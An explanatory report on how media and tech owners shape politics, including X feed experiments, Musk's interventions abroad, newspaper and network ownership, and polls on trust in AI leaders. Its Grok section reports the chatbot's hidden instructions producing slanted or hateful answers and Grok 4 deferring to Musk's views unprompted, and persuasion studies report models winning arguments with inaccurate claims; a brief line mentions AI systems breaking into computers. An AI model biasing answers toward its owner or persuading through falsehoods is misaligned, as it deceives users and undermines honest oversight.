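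To keep human behaviour from affecting their results, Ye and colleagues created 120 test accounts on X that never liked or replied to anything. The accounts collected 9.8 million posts around the election. New accounts that followed nobody got a feed that leaned right, but accounts that followed Democrats and left-leaning media saw more from the left, so X was not simply promoting one party to everyone. In a separate test by Fortune (2024), clicking "not interested in Elon Musk" on test accounts did not remove his posts.

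Some conservatives think X is biased against them instead. In *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, published on the conservative site NewsBusters, Schneider (2025) argues that X still boosts Democrats in Congress and holds back Republicans. Even if that were right, the feed could still favour right-wing activists, whose posts tend to be more provocative.

### What the feed does to political opinions

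The best evidence comes from an experiment that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid 4,965 active American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed before the experiment. The table shows the change in percentage points among people told to switch feeds, compared with similar people told to keep the feed they had.

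| | Switched to the algorithm | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. Turning the algorithm on moved people to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. This would also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

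Across all the political questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, or about an eighth of the typical spread of opinion. That is small for one person but could matter across a large platform. The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party, and the researchers did not measure votes. The result for switching the algorithm on depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen an unusual setting and might react differently from other users.

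In an experiment conducted a year before Musk endorsed Trump, X's feed algorithm showed users more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. The experiment did not examine why X had built the feed that way.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of deliberately reordering X users' feeds. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the opposing party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and a browser extension moved those posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

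After a week of this, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues, who later published the work in *Science*, compare each shift to about three years of the long-term American trend in these feelings. It is unclear how long the effects last.

About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers detected no significant change in how much participants used the site or how often they liked and reposted posts. An owner could probably make such a change without losing much business or alerting many users. But the researchers did the reordering themselves, so the result does not show that X has done it.

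To look for effects over a longer period, Theo Serlin and Chenoa Yorgason compared regular Twitter users with non-users before and after Musk's purchase. Using 145 survey questions, they found that users moved modestly to the right, a shift similar in size to the effect of watching Fox News, according to King's College London. Views on climate change, where Musk is less conservative, hardly moved. That exception makes the purchase a more convincing explanation, but people chose whether to use Twitter, and users may have been drifting apart from non-users for other reasons.

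### Musk's interventions in Germany and Britain

Musk began publicly supporting Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, in December 2024, two months before a national election. He wrote that only the AfD could save Germany, repeated the argument in a German newspaper and interviewed the party's leader, Alice Weidel, live on X. In the newspaper he said his investments in the country, which include a Tesla factory near Berlin, gave him the right to speak.

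The AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote, twice its share in 2021. It was already polling at 18 or 19 per cent when Musk endorsed it, so most of the increase came before his endorsement. The rest could also have come from the campaign's focus on immigration after an Afghan asylum seeker killed two people in January.

Musk's effect on the reach of political accounts on X is easier to see than his effect on votes. The Associated Press's *Musk boosts fortunes of hard-right figures in Europe on X* examined more than 20,000 posts by 11 hard-right figures in six countries. But it chose figures who had already had significant contact with Musk, and he may tend to notice accounts that are growing anyway.

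In Britain, Musk first supported Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing populist party Reform UK. He turned against Farage in January 2025, after Farage had distanced himself from some of Musk's attacks on British politicians and from Musk's support for the jailed far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Fortune (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that Musk had discussed with allies how to remove the prime minister, Keir Starmer, before the next election. Musk accused the government of failing victims of child grooming gangs and called the country's online safety law a threat to free speech. He later spoke at a London rally organised by Robinson and called for a change of government (Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom*).

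Musk's new favourite was Rupert Lowe, a member of parliament whom Reform had suspended. Lowe registered a party called Restore Britain in February 2026, and Musk endorsed it. In the three months to mid-April, Lowe's posts on X received 12.9 million likes, compared with 1.9 million for Farage's, according to Clark's *Rupert Lowe*. Musk has shared at least eight posts naming the party, and all but one got more than 10 million views (Financial Times, *Nigel Farage loses viral touch to Musk-backed Rupert Lowe*).

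In one week around the start of June, British politics made up more than a third of Musk's activity on X, almost three times as much as SpaceX, which was about to go public. Borrett, Rees and Suss (2026), in *Elon Musk shifts social media focus from SpaceX to UK far-right politics*, counted more than 110 posts, many about the murder of the student Henry Nowak. On the eve of the share sale, Musk called the mayor of Belfast a traitor to her people (Bilanz, *Elon Musk trainiert seine politische Chaosmaschine in Großbritannien*, 2026).

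Later that month Restore Britain won 6.8 per cent of the vote in a by-election in Makerfield, in the north of England (Kendix, 2026, *Elon Musk welcomes ‘Britain’s last hope’ Rupert Lowe to US*). That is a respectable result for a four-month-old party, but it falls far short of Lowe's dominance on X, where many of the people who like his posts may not live in Britain. A small party can still affect who wins by splitting the vote, and Farage accused Musk of helping Labour in this way.

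Many people suspect that X adjusted its ranking to help Lowe at Farage's expense, but Musk has more than 240 million followers, so his reposts alone could bring Lowe a very large number of views. X pays Lowe for popular posts, as it does other users, but PoliticsHome found no evidence that Musk controls how much any individual gets.

### Jeff Bezos and *The Washington Post*

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought *The Washington Post* for $250 million in 2013. For most of the next decade he had a reputation for leaving its journalists alone. Eleven days before the 2024 election, the paper announced that it would no longer endorse presidential candidates. Its editorial staff had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, and the *Post*'s reporters wrote that Bezos had made the decision.

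Bezos argued in the paper that endorsements don't change election results but do make readers think a newspaper is biased, at a time when trust in the press is very low. He admitted that the timing was bad. Critics suspected that he wanted to protect his companies from Trump, because executives from Blue Origin, his rocket company, met Trump on the day of the announcement. Bezos said he had not known about the meeting beforehand and that there was no bargain of any kind.

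Research partly supports his first point. In *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found that endorsements influence readers, but mainly when they are surprising, as when a left-leaning paper supports a Republican. The *Post* had not endorsed a Republican for president since Dwight Eisenhower in 1952, so its support for Harris would probably have persuaded very few people. That does not explain why Bezos decided so close to the election, when the change was bound to look political. More than 250,000 people cancelled their subscriptions within days.

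In February 2025 Jeff Bezos, the owner of The Washington Post, told its opinion section to write every day in support of "personal liberties and free markets". He said other newspapers could publish opposing views and readers could find every opinion on the internet. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned.

This is the clearest case of an owner giving an editorial order, because Bezos announced it himself. The order covered only opinion articles, and many earlier owners also chose their papers' politics. Its effect on readers' views is unknown. Before Virginia's 2005 election, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave randomly chosen households in the state free subscriptions to either the *Post* or its conservative rival, *The Washington Times*. In *Does the Media Matter?* (2009), they reported that both papers seemed to increase support for the Democratic candidate for governor.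 A newspaper's slant apparently does not always move readers in the direction its owner would expect.

### The Ellisons, CBS, CNN and TikTok

Larry Ellison co-founded the software company Oracle, which now rents computing power to AI developers. His son David runs Skydance, a film company that took over Paramount, the owner of the CBS television network, in August 2025. Larry Ellison's fortune backed the $8 billion deal.

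The takeover needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose chairman Trump had chosen. Three weeks before the approval, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit, which many lawyers had thought weak, in which Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with Harris. Skydance also promised the FCC that CBS would represent a range of viewpoints and appoint someone to review complaints of bias. The government may therefore have influenced the owner at least as much as the reverse.

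David Ellison said he wanted to serve the roughly 70 per cent of Americans between the centre-left and the centre-right. In October 2025 he bought The Free Press, an opinion and news site critical of the mainstream media, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December Weiss postponed a *60 Minutes* report about Venezuelans whom the Trump administration had sent to a prison in El Salvador. She said it needed more reporting, including a response from the administration. Sharyn Alfonsi, the correspondent, told colleagues the decision was political. CBS broadcast the report four weeks later.

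Nobody has shown that either Ellison ordered the delay. An owner who chooses an editor with similar views seldom needs to give orders, so this kind of influence is hard to prove from any single story. Researchers could detect it at CBS by comparing many broadcasts, as Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain did for local television stations that Sinclair, a conservative company, bought in 2017. *Local News and National Politics* (2019) found that after the purchase, these stations covered more national politics and moved to the right compared with other stations in the same cities, although they lost some viewers.

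In February 2026 Paramount also agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, for about $110 billion including debt. Paramount argued mainly that a larger company could compete better with Netflix. News made up a small part of the deal's value, but the deal would put two of the country's best-known news organisations under one family's control.

Larry Ellison indirectly owns about 6 per cent of TikTok's American business, less than many descriptions suggest. He owns about 40 per cent of Oracle, which owns 15 per cent of the joint venture that took over in January 2026. A 2024 law had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the American business, because Congress feared that China could collect Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. Oracle's role is more important than Ellison's stake suggests, because it also stores American users' data and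 oversees the security of the recommendation algorithm, which the venture planned to retrain on that data.

Within days of the change in ownership, some users accused TikTok of suppressing videos critical of immigration raids. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Videos on other subjects also had problems, which supports the company's explanation. The law moved the ability to manipulate the feed from owners Congress distrusted to owners it found acceptable, and outsiders still can't see how TikTok ranks videos.

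### Grok's instructions and its political answers

Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers questions on X. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, written instructions that the company adds to every conversation and users normally don't see. xAI can change the prompt in minutes at almost no cost, whereas retraining the model is slow and expensive. In 2025, several changes to the prompt had visible political effects.

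| 2025 | The instruction | What happened | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Users found the instruction when they asked Grok to explain its answers | An employee had acted without approval |
| May | Give a particular answer on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An unauthorised change |
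| July | Do not avoid well-supported "politically incorrect" claims | Two days later, Grok praised Hitler | An update had wrongly restored old instructions |

None of these episodes proves that Musk gave the order. The May case involved a subject he often posts about, but the company said the change had broken its rules and began publishing Grok's prompts afterwards.

A fourth case involves Musk more directly. On 10 July 2025, Grok's reply to a user named polarisation driven by misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates, a frequent concern of Musk's.

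In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), Stuart Thompson and colleagues at *The New York Times* then tested successive versions of Grok's published prompts by asking it 41 political questions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, which suggests that Musk could change Grok's politics, but not precisely.

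Grok may also follow its owner's views without being instructed to. The programmer Simon Willison asked a new version, Grok 4, which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, it searched X for Musk's opinions, although nothing in its prompt mentioned him. xAI soon added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

### How far a conversation with AI moves voters

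Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how well chatbots persuade people when instructed to. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for American campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

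*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51 per cent more persuasive, and a better prompt made it as much as 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive set-up shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. It persuaded them by making a great many factual claims, nearly a third of which were inaccurate.

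These effects are much larger than those of ordinary campaigning, which hardly changes votes in general elections. But the participants were paid to have a political conversation, and they reported opinions on a 100-point scale rather than casting votes. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tried to allow for the difficulty of reaching people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks LLM Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). They found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but thought traditional campaigning was still much easier to expand.

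The owner of a popular chatbot would have less trouble reaching people, because users come to it on their own and some of them ask about politics. The owner could also quietly bias its answers instead of having it argue openly for a candidate. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested the effect of such bias on about 300 Americans in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). Participants who discussed political topics with a model with a liberal or conservative bias tended to move towards its position, even when that position conflicted with their own party's.

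All these experiments tested whether chatbots can persuade people, not whether owners have used them to do so, because the researchers decided which side the model would take. In the Grok cases, a company's instructions changed the chatbot's political answers, but nobody has measured whether those answers changed any votes. Researchers could test whether such instructions affect people's opinions by randomly assigning them to use Grok under its old or new prompts, letting them ask whatever they liked, and comparing their opinions afterwards.

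## What surveys show about trust in AI leaders

Only a third of American adults are confident that the leaders of technology companies will act in the public's interest. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked about this between 16 and 23 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterms. Four per cent had a great deal of confidence and 29 per cent had a fair amount, while 45 per cent had little and 22 per cent had none. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) also gives the survey's results for other groups.

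| Group | Adults with at least a fair amount of confidence |
|---|---|
| The military | 75% |
| Police officers | 71% |
| Religious leaders | 56% |
| Journalists | 52% |
| Business leaders | 38% |
| Technology company leaders | 33% |
| Elected officials | 32% |

Ludwig (2026) wrote in *Key finding*, Pew's summary, that technology leaders scored lower than the other groups. In the full results, elected officials scored one point lower than technology leaders, but that gap is well within the margin of error, so the two groups are effectively tied for last place.

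Pew split its 3,525 respondents at random and asked one half about technology leaders and the other half about business leaders. With about 1,750 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be chance, so the 5-point gap in confidence between the two groups of leaders is probably real. But the gap is small, and most of the people who lack confidence in technology leaders would probably have said the same of business leaders in general.

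Pew's question did not mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of the leaders of companies that sell phones or run online shops. In October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters also did not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest.

Technology companies may have a better reputation than the people who run them. In Gallup's 2023 survey of confidence in American institutions, 26 per cent of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 14 per cent for big business. Pew found the reverse order for their leaders, though the two surveys were three years apart and used different questions.

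### Young adults' trust in nine executives

In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab, a firm that studies young people, gave Americans aged 18 to 34 a list of nine executives and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Euronews (2026) reports a sample of 1,088. The scores come from TechSpot, which reports Jensen Huang's rank but not his exact score.

| Executive | Company | Trust |
|---|---|---|
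| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | xAI, Tesla and SpaceX | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Between 26% and 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

A person can doubt that Pichai will be responsible with AI without hating him, so *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) goes too far in treating these results as evidence of deep loathing.

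The scores probably also exaggerate the distrust. For the five executives whose "don't trust" figures Wilkins gives, the "trust" and "don't trust" shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, so respondents apparently could not say that they didn't know. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would have had little reason to choose "trust". If half the sample did not recognise his name and everyone in that half chose "don't trust", his 24 per cent would mean that 48 per cent of those who knew him trusted him.

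Nobody has published how many respondents recognised each name, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect cannot explain the whole ranking, because Nadella is much less famous than Musk and ranked first. Most of the differences in the middle of the table are too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

The ranking doesn't follow the executives' views on regulation either. Amodei has asked for stronger safeguards and his company has funded Public First, but he scored slightly below Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. Young people either don't know about these differences or don't give him credit for them.

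The best figures on how adults of all ages view named leaders are older, dating from early 2025. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) found that 54 per cent had an unfavourable view of Musk and about two-thirds had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg. About three-quarters of Republicans viewed Musk favourably, while 85 per cent of Democrats viewed him unfavourably. Majorities of both parties disliked Zuckerberg. A question about "technology leaders" combines these different reactions, and the answer may depend on which leader a respondent thinks of first.

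### Opinions of political spending and influence

Fewer polls ask about the political power of technology companies and their owners. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 69 per cent of respondents said social media companies have too much power and influence in politics, 22 per cent said they have about the right amount and 6 per cent said they do not have enough (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). Fifty-five per cent said news organisations have too much. The question does not distinguish between the influence social media companies can have through their feeds and through their donations.

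Most people in the *Washington Post*/Ipsos poll disapproved of billionaires' campaign spending, and a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found similar disapproval of billionaires as advisers. In January 2025, just before Trump took office and set up DOGE, about six in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was a bad thing for a president to rely on billionaires for policy advice, and about one in ten said it was good. AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

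These objections are older than the AI industry's political spending. In July 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, Pew found that 80 per cent of Americans thought big campaign donors had too much influence over members of Congress, and 70 per cent thought the people in a member's own district had too little.

The Guardrails Alliance poll comes closest to testing the effect of AI money itself. Most respondents said an AI super PAC's support would put them off a candidate. The sponsor has an interest in the result, and questions of this type also have a known weakness. Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) that people are bad at judging how information would change their opinion. Many answer by saying whether they like the thing mentioned. For example, a Democrat who would never have voted for Darline Graham can truthfully say that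 AI money makes her less appealing, but that answer does not mean she lost a vote.

There is good evidence that most Americans dislike political spending by billionaires, but much weaker evidence about how many would change their vote because of it.

### AI's speed and what the government should do

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, ending the day before the AI companies signed Trump's accord.

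Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February but included a "not sure" option. In its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace", 2 per cent "too slowly" and 16 per cent "not sure". The "too quickly" share is almost the same in both polls, but AP-NORC has more people in the other two categories, perhaps because people without a firm opinion choose a moderate answer when they have to pick one. A YouGov poll in May put the "too quickly" share at 71 per cent, so the majority does not depend on one pollster's wording.

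About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This is awkward for Leading the Future and the White House, because the race with China is one of their main arguments for light regulation. But respondents did not have to choose between these aims, and someone who wants AI under human control may still oppose a particular law.

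Polls also show wide support for regulating AI. In April 2025, 69 per cent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 15 per cent disagreed, according to Quinnipiac University (2025). In the same poll, 73 per cent said businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. Among the young adults in the CNBC poll, 40 per cent wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36 per cent preferred an independent expert body and 8 per cent wanted no regulation.

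Both AI super PAC networks say they want national rules, so public support for regulation does not settle the dispute between them. In a YouGov poll, voters rejected the 2025 federal ban on state AI laws by about three to one. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the ban, commissioned the poll. Voters might answer very differently if asked about replacing state laws with strict national ones, which the ban did not offer.

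Neither party is widely trusted to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31 per cent of respondents approved of Trump's handling of it. When asked which party would do a better job, 23 per cent named the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party.

### What has changed since 2023

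Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in August 2023, mostly in the first nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was also 52 per cent in June 2026. News reports often describe a steep rise in concern about AI, and SSRS, the firm that conducts the survey, compares the 2026 figure with the 2021 one, but all of that rise had happened by August 2023.

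Since 2023, Bentley University and Gallup have also repeatedly asked people how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly and whether AI does more harm than good. For the trust question, the table shows the share who answered "a lot" or "some".

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
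| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | Nearly 40% |

By these measures, opinion became much worse by 2023, improved a little over the next two years and then worsened again. Gallup (2026) notes that trust in businesses on AI is still higher than in 2023 and 2024. In YouGov's polls, the share of adult citizens who expected AI to have positive effects on society also fell, from 32 per cent in August 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) to 26 per cent in January 2026. Each poll included about 1,100 people, so the fall is only just larger than chance would explain.

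*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a similar change in a much larger Pew survey from October 2026. More people worried that AI was moving too fast, and young adults accounted for much of the growth in concern about the environment and education.

The industry's political spending could have caused at most part of this, because concern had already reached its present level two years before Leading the Future registered as a super PAC. The spending might have contributed to the decline in 2026, but so might fears about jobs, new data centres and the reports of AI systems breaking into other computers. None of the pollsters asked people why they had changed their minds.

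In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stronger AI regulation, and found that 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 per cent of those polled wanted to slow AI's development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Pew's lower figure, 67 per cent with little or no confidence in technology leaders, does not necessarily show that trust has improved, because the questions differ. A person could trust an executive in general and still want somebody else to write the rules.

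### Party and age

In 2023 about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. By September 2026 the parties had diverged, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll saying AI was developing too fast.

That gap may be recent. In early June, YouGov (2026) found a much smaller one, with Democrats at 71 per cent and Republicans at 66 per cent. Independents were at 59 per cent. Between the two polls, Trump publicly opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. The pollsters may also have differed in how they classified independents who lean towards a party, which could change the gap even if nobody changed their mind.

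In May 2026 John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that the reputations of big technology companies had leaned left in his surveys for a decade, but that every AI company he examined except Anthropic had now shifted to the right. If this continues, trust in AI leaders could depend on party as heavily as opinion of Musk already does.

Young adults use AI the most, and they have become more negative about it. In June 2026, 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time Pew's surveys had found a majority in that age group. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall, according to Semafor. Young adults' trust in businesses on AI also fell more sharply than other people's.

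Young people are more worried than older people about some aspects of AI but not others. CBS News found them somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Polls conflict on the pace of AI. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about it than those over 60, while YouGov found that 28 per cent of people under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older people. The two polls used different age groups and dates, and neither result alone is a sound basis for a theory about young voters.

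### Britain and other countries

Other countries have fewer polls about AI leaders, so the comparisons mostly concern companies and products. Britons feel much as Americans do. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons said they were not fans of the big AI companies. Britain has no equivalent of the American super PACs, so people can evidently distrust AI companies without large-scale campaign spending to provoke them. Tobacco and gambling companies were still much more unpopular than AI companies in YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

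Americans are unusually negative about AI by world standards. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2024, 83 per cent of people in China agreed, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the average across countries rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025.

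Ipsos conducts these surveys online, so in countries where fewer people use the internet, its respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. This probably inflates the scores of some developing countries. People may also be careful about criticising a technology their government promotes. It is fairer to compare the United States with Canada, where 40 per cent agreed, and the gap between them is negligible.

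### Wording, sponsors and online panels

In May 2026 Leading the Future published a poll with very different results from all of these. RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters online about AI's impact, and Axios reports that 52 per cent expected it to be positive and 36 per cent negative. Among Republicans, 60 per cent expected a positive impact.

Four months earlier, in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), only 26 per cent of adult citizens expected positive effects on society. Another 18 per cent chose "neither positive nor negative". If RMG gave no neutral option, some of these people would have had to pick a side in its survey. But even if all of them had chosen "positive", the total would have been only 44 per cent.

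Something else must explain the rest. Registered voters are older and better educated than the whole population. Earlier questions in a survey can also make people feel better or worse about a subject, and respondents might take "impact" to mean the impact on medicine, the economy or their own lives. Axios did not report the exact wording or the earlier questions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), people expected more harm than benefit to both society and themselves, so RMG's result remains an outlier.

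A sponsor with an interest in a poll's result can skew it without faking data. It can choose favourable wording, ask a dozen questions and publish only the two with the answers it likes best. The Guardrails Alliance, the AI Policy Institute and the Institute for Family Studies had the same opportunity to do this as Leading the Future. Their results are closer to those of pollsters with no stake in the outcome, which is a reason to believe them a little more.

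Independent pollsters also measure different things when they ask about trust. Pew asks about acting in the public's interest, and Generation Lab asked about acting responsibly on AI. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a poll from 13 November, asks about trustworthiness in general, while Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asks whether AI companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy". Someone who thinks Altman is honest but expects him to put OpenAI's investors first might reasonably answer yes to the last two questions and no to Pew's. Percentages from these questions therefore should not appear on the same trend line.

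How pollsters recruit respondents also matters. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC recruit their panels by random sampling, often by writing to randomly chosen addresses. YouGov mostly surveys people who volunteered to take online surveys, then weights the sample to match the population. Volunteers probably spend more time online than most people and may know more about AI, and weighting by age or education does not fully correct for that.

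Volunteer panels are particularly unreliable for young adults, because some respondents lie about their age or click at random to earn a reward. In a 2023 poll of one such panel, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent. AI has made fake respondents harder to catch. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to complete online surveys, and it passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to detect inattentive people and bots.

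These weaknesses affect the exact numbers more than the overall findings. Clear majorities of Pew's and AP-NORC's random panels and of YouGov's volunteers said AI was moving "too fast". The nine executives' scores are less reliable because they come from a single forced-choice poll of young adults.

### Why people use AI and distrust the people who make it

AI use has grown quickly, but its makers have not become popular. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 per cent. YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI at some point as of February 2026, but 58 per cent trusted it little or not at all.

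People can find a chatbot useful without trusting the company that makes it. They can check whether a recipe works or an email reads well, but they cannot check whether OpenAI will be careful with its next model, which is closer to what Pew asks about. Morning Consult found that people's most positive associations with AI companies were practical, such as access to information and help with scientific research.

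Giving up AI also does very little about the things people fear. If a truck driver worried about automation stops using ChatGPT, the driver loses a useful tool and the number of self-driving trucks stays the same. Some employees can't give up AI because their employers expect them to use it.

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses AI to create assignments. She also worries about its effects on children and complains that the government will let the companies "do whatever they want". She can consistently use AI and hold these views, just as most drivers want carmakers to face safety rules.

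Leading the Future believes that wider use will reduce the hostility. So far the national figures don't support this, since concern rose from 50 to 52 per cent in the year to June 2026 while use was growing. But they cannot rule it out. Suppose 50 per cent of users and 30 per cent of non-users have a positive view of AI, and that trying it turns a non-user into a typical user. If the share of users rises from 49 to 62 per cent, as it did in NORC's surveys, the national figure rises only from about 40 to 42 per cent, a gain that a few bad news stories could easily cancel out.

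A better test would follow the same people over time, comparing those who start using AI with similar people who don't. Better still, researchers could give free chatbot subscriptions to randomly chosen non-users and ask them months later about the chatbot and the company's leaders. Using the chatbot might well make people like it more without changing how much they trust Altman.

### How much the issue matters to voters

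The Blue Rose Research survey ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. Axios rated it much higher in May, when it suggested thinking of AI as a candidate on the November ballot, as important as jobs, the economy and immigration.

Eight in ten adults want the government to keep AI under human control, which is consistent with that ranking. AP-NORC asked how important this aim was, without comparing it to the price of food. People can call any number of things very important, but they have to choose between them in a ranking. The ranking is a better guide to how people vote, because a voter usually has to accept a candidate's position on AI along with everything else.

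Surveys that rank AI as a separate issue may understate its influence, since some people who name jobs or electricity prices as their main concern are partly thinking about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, a truck driver in Minnesota said his biggest worry about AI was losing his job, but a survey would probably count him as a voter who cares about the economy.

Distrust of both parties also makes it harder for opinion about AI to affect elections. Someone who wants AI to slow down but thinks neither party would do it has no obvious candidate to support. A local vote on a data centre gives that person a much simpler choice.

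## How opposition to AI and its owners reached the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and opponents of building won 40 of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters across all the measures voted against data centres. Democrats who had campaigned against the building boom also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia that day. The local votes are the better guide to public opinion on data centres, because votes for governor also reflect views on taxes, schools and the party in the White House.

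### The 41 measures

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) reports Ballotpedia's count of the results. Ballotpedia is an online encyclopedia of elections. Voters approved all 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected all 13 that would have permitted or supported them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centres.

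| What the measure proposed | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
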